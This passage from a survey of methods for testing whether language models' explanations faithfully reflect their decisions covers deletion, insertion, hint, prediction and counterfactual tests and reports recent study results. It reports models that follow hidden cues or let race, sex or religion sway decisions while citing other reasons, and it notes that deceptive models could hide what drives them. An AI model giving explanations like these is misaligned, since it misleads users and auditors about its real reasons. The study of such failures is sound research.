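- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the input, r is the cited evidence, and m is the probability the model gives to the label it originally assigned. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model needed the cited words, while a low sufficiency score is good because it means those words were enough by themselves. "Sufficiency gap" is a clearer name for the second score, since it is odd for a low score to mean "sufficient".

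Suppose the guard model gives "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" a probability of 0.92 for "unsafe". Without "kill" the probability falls to 0.35, and with "kill" alone it is 0.85. The comprehensiveness of the evidence span "kill" is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, and its sufficiency gap is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. Both scores support "kill" as the reason. If the justification had highlighted "garden" instead, deleting that word might have lowered the probability only to 0.91, and comprehensiveness would have been 0.01. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, when deleting the highlighted words raises the probability.

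A justification that highlighted the whole prompt would do well on both scores, because deleting everything removes whatever mattered and keeping everything leaves the model's probability unchanged. The test therefore has to control how much a justification may cite. For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues either delete as many words as people marked on average in the dataset, or delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also delete words in random order for comparison. On film reviews, random deletion lowered the model's probability by 0.058 on average and deletion in LIME's order lowered it by 0.187, so nearly a third of the drop under LIME's order would have come from removing any words at all.

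Deletion tests can miss a real cause when the input contains two. If the user asks how to "kill or poison" the weeds, and either verb is enough for the label, deleting "kill" barely changes the score, so the test would wrongly count against a justification that cites "kill". The test can also wrongly support a justification, because deleting a word can break the sentence, and the broken sentence may cause part of any change in the score, as with the blanks in SHAP.

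It is also unclear what to delete when the justification is a newly written sentence rather than words taken from the input. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) turns the stated reason into a new input and checks whether it gets the same label. One test used e-SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A model was given a sentence about many people standing outside a building talking, and the claim that they were having a chat before going in to work. It predicted "neither", with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned this explanation into a new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". The model predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, so its stated reason didn't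 lead to its original label.

This test works only where explanations have a predictable form. Atanasova and colleagues relied on templates such as "X is the same as Y", could rebuild fewer than half of the e-SNLI inputs, and found no way to rebuild inputs for one of their three datasets. A justification can also pass the test without giving the actual reason for the decision. Suppose the guard model's justification for blocking the stuck-process prompt is that the answer could help an attacker. The rebuilt prompt might be "How do I take someone's server offline?" The guard model may well label that unsafe too, in which case the false justification would pass.

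### Adding a word and looking for it

Atanasova and colleagues' other test adds words instead of removing them. In one example, a model was given a description of a man in a black suit and the claim "A tall person in a suit." It predicted "neither", with the explanation "Not all men are tall." When the claim was changed to "A tall person in a blue suit", the prediction switched to "contradiction", but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person." Adding "blue" changed the label, but the explanation didn't mention it, so the explanation counts as unfaithful under this test. The researchers found such words with a second model trained to suggest them, or by trying random adjectives and adverbs.

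An inserted word might change the label indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this, but assume that the explanation should still point to the inserted word, because inserting it changed the label. This requirement is fair if the reader wants to know what would change the label, but less so if the explanation correctly reports the part of the input that received the model's attention.

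A bigger problem is that this test considers only insertions that change the label. A model can pass every time by repeating the whole input in its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore also count insertions that leave the label alone. Their score, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between "the word changed the label" and "the explanation mentioned the word". Suppose an experimenter makes 200 insertions:

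| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Label changed | 30 | 70 |
| Label unchanged | 10 | 90 |

With a, b, c and d for the four counts, reading across, the formula is:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The numerator is 30 × 90 − 70 × 10 = 2,000, and the denominator is the square root of 100 × 100 × 40 × 160, which is 8,000. The score is therefore 0.25, where 1 would mean that the explanations mention exactly the words that changed the label. The original test would have used only the top row of the table, giving 30%.

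If the model instead mentions every inserted word, the counts become 100, 0, 100 and 0, and the top of the fraction is 100 × 0 − 0 × 100 = 0. If it never mentions the word, the counts are 0, 100, 0 and 100, and the top is again zero. In both cases the bottom is zero too, so the score is strictly undefined, but Cheah and colleagues count it as zero. Mentioning 60% of the words at random gives 60, 40, 60 and 40, which also produces a score of zero. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model's expected score is positive only if it mentions the words that mattered more often than the words that didn't. This property matters even more when developers use the score as a training reward.

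Phi-CCT has its own distortion, because it depends on how often the insertions change the label. In the table they did so half the time, but random words rarely do. On one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed the label that Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, assigned. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 insertions change the label, and that the model still mentions 30% of the words that changed it and 10% of those that didn't. The model then mentions three words that changed the label and 99 that didn't, so the score falls from 0.25 to 0.07, although the explanations are no worse.

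This score favors short explanations, which mention less of everything. Qwen looked more faithful when told to be concise than when told to be comprehensive. To avoid this problem, Siegel and colleagues propose another measure, F-AUROC. They request explanations at several lengths and, for each length, record how often the explanations mention words that changed the label and how often they mention words that didn't. They plot one rate against the other and take the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for a model whose mentions carry no information and 1 for a perfect one. With the single pair of rates above, 30% and 10%, the area is 0.60 no matter how rare the label changes are.

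Both measures detect mentions by matching strings, so a synonym counts as an omission, while "the word 'blue' is irrelevant here" counts as a mention. The test inserts only single adjectives and adverbs, so it can't show whether a justification mentions a verb like "kill" when the decision depends on it. Insertion, like deletion, also misses redundant causes. If the guard model already labels a prompt unsafe, adding a second alarming word won't change the label, even if that word would have been enough by itself.

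### Hints and incomplete explanations

Many tests of reasoning traces insert a hint, rather than a word, into the prompt. Lewis-Lim and colleagues, for example, used a Stanford professor's opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer and its trace doesn't mention the hint, the test counts the trace as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that this confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation involves a vast number of operations, so any short description of it must leave things out. A trace could omit the hint and still accurately report other steps that mattered.

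To separate the two, they had models answer each question 128 times and asked how likely it was that at least one of k traces mentioned the hint. If n traces reach the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the estimate is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 2 of 10 traces mention the hint, the chance that at least one sampled trace mentions it is 0.20 for one trace and 1 − C(8, 4)/C(10, 4) = 1 − 70/210 ≈ 0.67 for four, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, this chance came close to 0.9 with 16 traces when the hint was the professor's opinion. Extra traces hardly raised it when the hint was hidden in the formatting or in metadata. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of the traces that didn't mention the professor were incomplete.

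The result shows that these models can mention the professor, and that a single trace poorly represents what they might write. But the figure rises with k as long as the model sometimes mentions the hint, and a person appealing a label normally receives one explanation, not 16. If that explanation leaves out the factor that changed the label, the reader is misinformed whether we call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete. The distinction matters more to a developer, who might fix incompleteness by asking for longer explanations.

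### Predicting other labels

Prediction tests, which measure simulatability, don't need a list of words to search for. Mayne and colleagues give a second model the original question, the answer to it, and a related question. This predictor guesses how the first model will answer the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

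NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor's accuracy rises from 70% to 79% with the explanation, the gain is 0.30, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 percentage points possible. If accuracy instead falls from 70% to 64%, the gain is −0.20 and the explanation has misled the predictor. The predictor sees the original answer in both conditions, so an explanation that merely repeats the answer produces no gain.

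The division makes easy and hard tasks comparable, but it magnifies noise when the predictor is already accurate. If accuracy without the explanation is 96%, one extra percentage point gives a gain of 0.25.

What the score measures depends on which related prompts are chosen. The true justification of the stuck-process label cites the word "kill", while the false one mentions an attacker. If the related prompt is "How do I kill a frozen process on my server?", both justifications lead the predictor to expect "unsafe", which is correct, so a test made up of such prompts couldn't tell them apart. If the related prompt is "How do I stop a stuck process on my server?", the true justification suggests "safe" and the false one suggests "unsafe". The guard model labels this prompt safe, so only the true justification leads to a correct prediction.

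Mayne and colleagues describe three poor ways to choose the related questions used to test an explanation. One is to change a single factor at a time, which can't reveal whether the explanation captures how several factors combine. Another is to insert random words or let a language model edit freely, which can produce nonsense. When they applied an existing editing method to breast cancer records, it produced medically impossible patients. The third is to move so far from the original question that predicting the model's answer requires information the explanation doesn't provide. In an example they take from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Someone who accepts the explanation still has to guess what weight the model would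 assign to a dollar bill.

Their solution is to use real records that differ from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age group and cholesterol level. This keeps the questions realistic, but it works most easily for tabular data. Prompts to a guard model have no fixed set of features, so an experimenter would have to decide what makes two prompts neighbours.

An explanation could also help for reasons unrelated to the model that wrote it. For example, a sensible paragraph about heart disease might improve anyone's guesses about heart disease. Mayne and colleagues control for this by substituting an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. If the model's own explanation helps more than the substitute, it contains some information specific to that model. Self-explanations kept a small lead in this comparison, but most of the raw gain would have appeared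 with another model's explanation.

The maximum score is often below 1 because a model that doesn't always give the same answer to a question is partly unpredictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated the maximum as the score of a predictor that always names the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, this maximum was 77.8% and the measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness explained less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

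### Asking the model for a counterfactual

A model can also justify a label by giving an edit to the text that should change it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) uses three steps. The model labels a text, rewrites it with as few changes as possible so that the label should change, and then labels the rewritten version. The flip rate is the share of rewrites that do change the label.

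The flip rate means little by itself, because a model could replace every blocked prompt with "What is the capital of France?" and succeed every time. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore also measure closeness:

closeness = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. If we count in words, changing "kill" to "stop" in the ten-word stuck-process prompt takes one replacement, so closeness is 1 − 1/10 = 0.90. The question about France shares no words with the original, so its closeness is 0.

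High scores on both measures show that the model found a small edit that works, but not that it used any information about its own decision. Most people could flip a model's label on a film review by changing "wonderful" to "dreadful", without knowing anything about the model. A swap like Mayne and colleagues' would help here too, because if another model's edits flip the label just as often, the flip rate is evidence of general competence rather than self-knowledge. The last step also needs a fresh conversation, since a model that remembers which label it was aiming for could give that label.

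Edits can look more sensible to people while being worse guides to the model's behaviour. When Kalyvas and colleagues had models name the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with evidence that people had marked, but they flipped the label less often. An evaluator who considered only the size of the edits and their agreement with people would have preferred this method.

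### Do the tests measure faithfulness or consistency?

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that none of the existing tests measures faithfulness. The tests only compare a model's outputs with each other, and a model could produce matching labels and explanations through separate internal processes. Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They note that a model trained to deceive could keep its answers and explanations consistent while hiding what drives them.

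A comparison of eight tests on the same 11 models supports the argument. On e-SNLI, the tests rated between 1% and 65% of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations as faithful. GPT-2, a much weaker model, often scored exactly 0% or 100%. Its label mostly stayed the same when the input was edited, so it failed tests that require the label to change and passed tests that require it to stay the same. A model can therefore score 100% just because its output doesn't respond to the edits.

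Some of this disagreement is expected. Several of the tests edit the reasoning trace and check whether the label depends on its text, while others check whether the explanation names an inserted word. A model can have causal faithfulness without explanatory faithfulness, or the reverse, so it may deserve a high score on one test and a low score on another. Disagreement between two tests of the same kind would be more worrying.

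Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, computes how much each input word contributed to the label and to the explanation, then measures how similar the two patterns are. Suppose "kill", "process" and "server" have contributions of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.1 to the guard model's label, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 to the story about the attacker. The cosine similarity between the two lists is about −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the label and the story evidently drew on different words. CC-SHAP reveals somewhat more than comparing outputs does but, like the highlights in G-TEx, it can't show whether an explanation misstates the role of a word that did influence the label. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency.

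Their objection is right about what passing the test can establish, but it has less force when an explanation fails. If adding "blue" changes the label and the explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation has left out something that made a difference, whatever the internal process was. The test also does more than compare two of the model's statements, because the experimenter changes the input and observes the effect. That effect may be all that matters to a user trying to get a harmless prompt through, but it isn't enough for someone worried about deliberate deception, because a deceptive model could behave well on every input in the test.

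### Unnatural inputs and unstable outputs

Herrewijnen and colleagues raise more practical problems with tests that edit the input. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and a missing comma or an extra space can affect their output. Edited text may be unnatural enough to make a model refuse to answer, and text written by a language model may contain patterns that influence the tested model. Any of these could change or preserve a label for reasons unrelated to the justification.

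Experimenters can reduce most of these problems, though with some drawbacks. Siegel and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next piece of text, which removes most of the variation between runs. They also had a language model rate how natural each edited sentence was. They kept only the best 5%, because the best 20% still included many very unnatural sentences. If the deployed classifier varies between runs, repeating the test makes more sense than removing the variation. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated theirs three times and found that most scores changed considerably, because the models wrote different explanations each time.

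Trivial edits can also change a model's labels, so the effect of deleting a cited word should be compared with the effect of a trivial edit. Suppose deleting the cited word changes 40% of a guard model's labels. If deleting a comma changes only 3%, the cited words plainly matter, but if it changes 35%, the test has mostly measured how easily any small edit changes the model's labels.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a model may keep its label after losing the relevant words, for example by still assigning a sentiment to a review with no sentiment words left in it. They note that this could be evidence against an explanation that cited those words, but it isn't always. If a user writes "How do I kill my neighbour without getting caught?", deleting "kill" leaves a prompt whose meaning is still easy to guess. A guard model that fills in the gap will keep the label "unsafe", even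 if "kill" was important to its original decision.

Hint tests have a further weakness, which Mayne and colleagues call the vanishing signal problem. The tests can only examine cases in which the model follows the hint, and better models follow fewer hints. If a model changes its answer on 300 of 1,000 questions, a researcher has 300 explanations to check. If its successor changes only five answers, probably on unusual questions, the test reveals almost nothing about the successor's explanations, even though its labels have improved. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Prediction tests avoid this problem because they use differences that ought to affect the answer, such as a change in a patient's symptoms, and better models will still respond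 to those.

### Testing the tests

A faithfulness test can be checked on a model whose reasons are known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such models by changing what a model believes, usually by stating the new fact in its prompt. One version believes that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The test then scores both explanations for the same version of the model. A good test should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the planted belief, which guessing would do half the time.

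One study examined seven kinds of test on two small open models and four tasks, and none consistently beat guessing. The insertion test never rated the right explanation above the wrong one. This makes it look worse than it is, because the test gives only a yes or a no, and the study counted a tie as a failure. A tie means that the test failed to distinguish the explanations, not that it chose the wrong one. Tests did far better when they measured how much the label's probability moved instead of whether the label changed. For one test, which replaces the written reasoning with three dots, this raised the success rate on simple facts from under 1% to 82%.

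The method can fail because a planted belief may not take hold. On a task about capital cities, the edited models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the other one more than half the time, so poor results there may not be due to flaws in the tests. The edits worked reliably on simple facts, but even on those, the test with the three dots was correct 82% of the time for Qwen-2.5-7B and only 28% of the time for Gemma-2-9B. A developer would therefore have to check a test on each model before trusting it.

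## Do models' explanations reveal what drove their labels?

Early tests suggested that models' explanations often don't reveal what drove their answers. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added a cue to multiple-choice questions to push models towards one option. In one version, a user's remark suggested an answer; in another, the correct option in every worked example was (A). Models often switched to the cued option and justified it on other grounds, without mentioning the cue. The researchers compared answers with and without the cue, so they knew that the reasoning left out something that had influenced the answers.

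Many later hint tests kept this design. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) points out that checking only whether a trace mentions the cue is a weak test. Suppose a user adds "I'm sure this is fine" to a prompt, and the guard model's trace reads, "The user is sure this is fine. The prompt is about server maintenance. Safe." The trace mentions the remark but doesn't indicate that it decided the label. The researchers therefore count how often a trace records the decision to follow the cue. This count depends on which language model judges the traces. GPT-5.6-Luna found such decisions more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did for every model tested, although the two judges ranked the models similarly.

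Cue tests reveal less about newer models because those models follow planted cues less often. The tests also cover only the factor the experimenter planted, so finding out whether a model's stated reasons for refusing a loan are its real reasons requires a test on ordinary loan applications.

### Predicting labels in ordinary cases

Mayne and colleagues ran such a test in January 2026 on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 1,000 pairs of similar inputs from each of seven datasets. Three datasets covered heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. Another three covered whether an employee will leave, whether a person earns over $50,000, and whether a bank customer will open a deposit account. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five predictor models guessed the second label in each pair, with and without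 seeing the explanation of the first.

Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate. The normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered, ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, eliminating about a third of their errors.

Very small models gave the worst explanations, but beyond a fairly small size, larger models were not consistently better. The gain rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, from 11.0% to 35.6%, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 3 Flash. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made no clear difference. Readers predicted the labels better from the explanations written for users, which averaged 135 words, than from the Qwen models' full reasoning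 traces, which averaged 722.

The subject mattered more than the model. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some explanations made predictions worse (Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30.4%). Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on written questions designed to expose social stereotypes. Qwen3-32B's gain was 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B's was 2.9%, compared with about 35% for each on the main datasets. These low gains are discouraging for guard models, which classify free text and often apply contested rules. However, both low-scoring datasets deal with social groups and values, so the low gains could be due to the subject rather than the format.

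Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to forecast too many label changes after small changes to the input. When the label stayed the same, Qwen3-32B, acting as a predictor, wrongly forecast a change 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% of the time with one. A list of plausible reasons for the original label might have this effect even if those reasons had not driven that label.

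Better predictors also gained less from the explanations. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, and Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 76.9%. The gain therefore depends on both the explanation and the predictor, and it may fall when a developer switches to a stronger predictor, even if the explanations haven't changed.

Language models can also predict one another's labels without seeing an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict a text classifier's labels from only a task description and the category names. They chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore have scored 50%, but on several datasets the models scored above 70%, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions only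 a little. A different model had written the prose explanations, so the experiment did not test self-explanations. It still shows why an accuracy of 82% means little until one subtracts the predictor's accuracy without explanations, as Mayne and colleagues did.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues report how often all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation for ten of the models. The share ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. They call these explanations highly misleading. That goes a little beyond what they measured, because all five predictors might have guessed wrong without the explanation too.

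The count can also include honest explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". If that was true, nobody could have reliably predicted its next choice, but the test would still count a wrong guess against the explanation.

GPT-5.2's explanation is harder to excuse in the dilemma described earlier, where it reversed its choice when the researchers swapped the sexes. In one version, four men were in a car that would hit a barrier if it stayed on course, and four women were crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, writing that doing so "is generally preferred over swerving" and that a car should not intentionally hit pedestrians even if they are crossing illegally. In the other version, with the women in the car and the men crossing, it chose to swerve into the men.

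Both reasons applied equally to the second case, and neither mentioned sex. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 made the same reversal after giving a similar reason, which makes chance less likely.

Another explanation left out details that may have affected the label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive manager earned over $50,000. Its explanation called her occupation "the dominant factor" and discussed the pay gap between women and men, but did not mention race or marital status. When the description changed to a divorced Black woman in the same job, the model predicted that she earned less. Because both details changed at once, it is unclear which one mattered, but at least one did unless the model was simply inconsistent.

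Despite such cases, Mayne and colleagues found little sign overall that models mainly conceal their use of sensitive attributes. In the income data, changing a person's race, sex or age made a highly misleading explanation no more likely. In the breast cancer data, the largest increase came from changing the radiation therapy feature, which made such an explanation 1.83 times as likely. The researchers conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task.

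### Do models know something about themselves?

Mayne and colleagues' swap test measures what a model's own explanation adds beyond one from another model that gave the same label. The other model always came from a different family. This table gives the normalized gains, averaged over the three leading models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference, in points |
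|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Small mismatches are due to rounding. The model's own explanation did better in every family, by a margin too consistent to attribute to chance. These margins are in points of normalized gain, not accuracy. Predictors were right about 72% of the time without an explanation, so a gain of 4.3% of the remaining 28 points is about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, or 12 more correct guesses per 1,000. For Gemma 3, the advantage is about five more correct guesses per 1,000.

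One example shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee in an entry-level sales job would soon leave. In their explanations, GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stressed her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. In the second input, she had a higher degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted she would stay, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted she would leave. All five predictors correctly guessed each model's second prediction when they had that model's explanation, and all five guessed incorrectly when they had the other model's explanation.

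Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of "privileged access to self-knowledge". A model might get this access by reading its reasoning trace when it writes the explanation. But the Gemma 3 models don't write reasoning traces and still had an advantage, so Mayne and colleagues suggest that some introspection occurs.

A simpler possibility is that a model's labels and explanations draw on the same general assumptions. A model that treats short tenure as a cause of quitting will do so both when it assigns a label and when it is asked for a reason. Its explanation would then predict its labels well even if the model had no access to how it reached the particular label being explained. Two doctors trained at different hospitals could show the same pattern, since each doctor's general opinions about a disease would predict their own diagnoses better than the other doctor's opinions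 would.

A stricter test would compare two explanations from the same model, one from the run that produced the label and one from a separate run that reached the same label. Both would reflect the model's general beliefs, so only a better result for the first would suggest that it contains information about the particular decision.

The swap also doesn't rule out that outsiders could get this information. The substitute explanations came from models explaining their own labels, and none of those models had studied the model whose explanations were replaced. An observer who had seen a few hundred of GPT-5.2's labels might well have noticed that tenure affected them.

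Another model's explanation produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. Most of what a reader learned would therefore also appear in a competent model's explanation of such a case, and only a small part was specific to the model that made the decision. Such an explanation may be enough for a user who wants a rough idea of which inputs pass, but an auditor who wants to know how one company's classifier differs from the others needs the part specific to that classifier.

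### Can a model find the edit that changes its label?

If a model can identify what drove its label, it should be able to change the input just enough to reverse that label. Two studies of such edits appear to conflict on whether models can do this.

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models classified film reviews and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Larger models were much better at reversing their own labels. On film reviews with the basic prompt, the flip rate rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. Across all tests, each doubling of model size added about 12 percentage points to the flip rate.

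The flip rate cannot keep rising this fast for long, since it cannot exceed 100%. The rise had already slowed among the larger models. With the basic prompt, going from 32 to 72 billion parameters raised Qwen's flip rate on film reviews by only two points and lowered it by one on the sentence pairs.

Kalyvas and colleagues found that asking models to name the key evidence before editing made their explanations look more human. In 15 of 20 comparisons, edits made with this prompt agreed best with the evidence people had marked. They also conclude that the prompt makes explanations less faithful, but it did not reliably raise or lower the flip rate. The average was 63% with this prompt, 62% with the basic prompt, and 65% when the model could see its earlier answer in the conversation. The prompt did lower the flip rate of the two largest Qwen models in both tasks, by as much as 11 points on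 film reviews.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author as the test on 18 models, had less favourable results. It used small artificial datasets about incomes, house prices and heart disease. The house price dataset, for example, contained all 1,600 combinations of floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors within set ranges, so the researchers could get the model's label for every possible house and find the smallest change that would reverse any given label.

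When asked only for a change that would reverse the label, the seven models nearly always found one, but it was usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three datasets. On house prices, its edits exceeded the smallest successful edit by an average of 42% of the distance across the whole dataset. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house available in its answer 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That answer is correct, but a homeowner could learn almost nothing from it about where the model switches from one label to the other.

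When asked for the smallest possible change, the models made edits that were too small. On the income data, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Even with this instruction, they found a smallest successful change only 15% of the time.

Mayne and colleagues checked several possible causes of the failed edits. Unstable labels were not the cause, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, where 91% of its failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the whole problem either, because o3 compared distances perfectly in a separate test. A sample of 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model described the decision boundary as if it belonged to some other system, and never addressed what the model itself would answer. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

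The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that large models can usually edit a text so that their own label for it changes. They differ on how small the edits were because they measured different things. Kalyvas and colleagues compared each edit with the original text, without knowing the smallest edit that would have changed the label. Their prompt includes an example review that calls a film "dull, predictable" and says it "failed to engage the audience". The edited version calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. The edit keeps most of the sentence's structure, but it doesn't show whether removing "dull" would have been enough to change the label.

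The tasks also require different knowledge. General knowledge is often enough to reverse the label of a film review, but whether a model starts labelling houses expensive at 4,000 square feet or 4,500 depends only on that model's own behaviour. A model can therefore change a house's size in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

The findings on model size can be reconciled in the same way. The 2025 study found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but the smallest model it tested had 27 billion parameters, and Kalyvas and colleagues found most of the improvement in models smaller than that. In practice, a refused applicant who reads "with an income of $200,000 you would have qualified" should not assume that $70,000 would have been too little.

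### Factors that rarely appear in the reasoning

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences on models' decisions that the models' reasoning leaves out, without specifying those influences in advance. A language model reads a sample of job, loan or university applications and proposes attributes that might sway a decision. It then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it, and the model under test decides on both. The researchers call the attribute an unverbalized bias if one version succeeds significantly more often and the reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

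In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. The applications in one pair differed only in a sentence about religion. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one application and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Read alone, either explanation would look like an ordinary credit decision.

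Similar effects appeared across the seven models. In hiring, five favoured female candidates and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. They usually didn't cite those attributes. Two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. The effects were mostly between two and six percentage points. Rewriting an application to change one attribute can accidentally change others, so the researchers ran a quality check and discarded 42% of the proposed attributes. They acknowledge that some flawed rewrites may remain. The researchers also tested the method on known biases. When they instructed a model to apply a bias secretly, the method found 85% of the biases. It raised no false alarm when the model stated its bias openly.

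Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models' did. For one attribute related to race, 67.5% of its ordinary responses did so, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But in loan decisions, its responses sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to dismiss it as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as citing the attribute. If the attribute did affect the decision, the dismissal would be false, and arguably worse for the reader than not mentioning the attribute at all.

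These results seem to contradict the finding that changing race, sex or age did not produce more misleading explanations. This is partly because the tests can detect different things. An attribute that shifts approvals by 3.7 points changes relatively few labels, so an explanation that omits it will still lead to correct predictions most of the time. Mayne and colleagues could therefore measure a substantial gain for a model that treats some applicants differently because of their religion. Comparing thousands of paired applications reveals this difference in treatment, which neither the average gain nor a single explanation would show.

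### Do people learn as much as models do?

The test on 18 models used language models as predictors, and the same explanations may help people less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up to a yes-or-no question, first after seeing only its answer to the original question, and then after seeing its explanation as well.

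With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a normalized gain of about 5%, and may be due to chance. Hong and Roth note that the study was too small to detect small effects reliably. The gain in accuracy does almost nothing to justify the much larger rise in confidence.

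Language models that did the same task improved by about 15 or 30 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So a large gain for a model is weak evidence that a person would benefit.

The volunteers' comments suggest why explanations helped so little. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, but sometimes a vivid detail misled people. After GPT-4 compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer inferred that it would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth list this among the cases where a persuasive explanation turned a correct guess into a wrong one. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may write more useful explanations, but also more persuasive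 ones.

### Why a good average does not certify one explanation

The rise of about ten points for GPT-5.2 is a net figure. For every 100 guesses, explanations might have corrected 10 and made no right guesses wrong, or corrected 18 and made eight right guesses wrong. A reader with a single explanation can't tell whether it is helpful, because the misleading ones don't look any worse, as the argument about trajectories and pedestrians shows.

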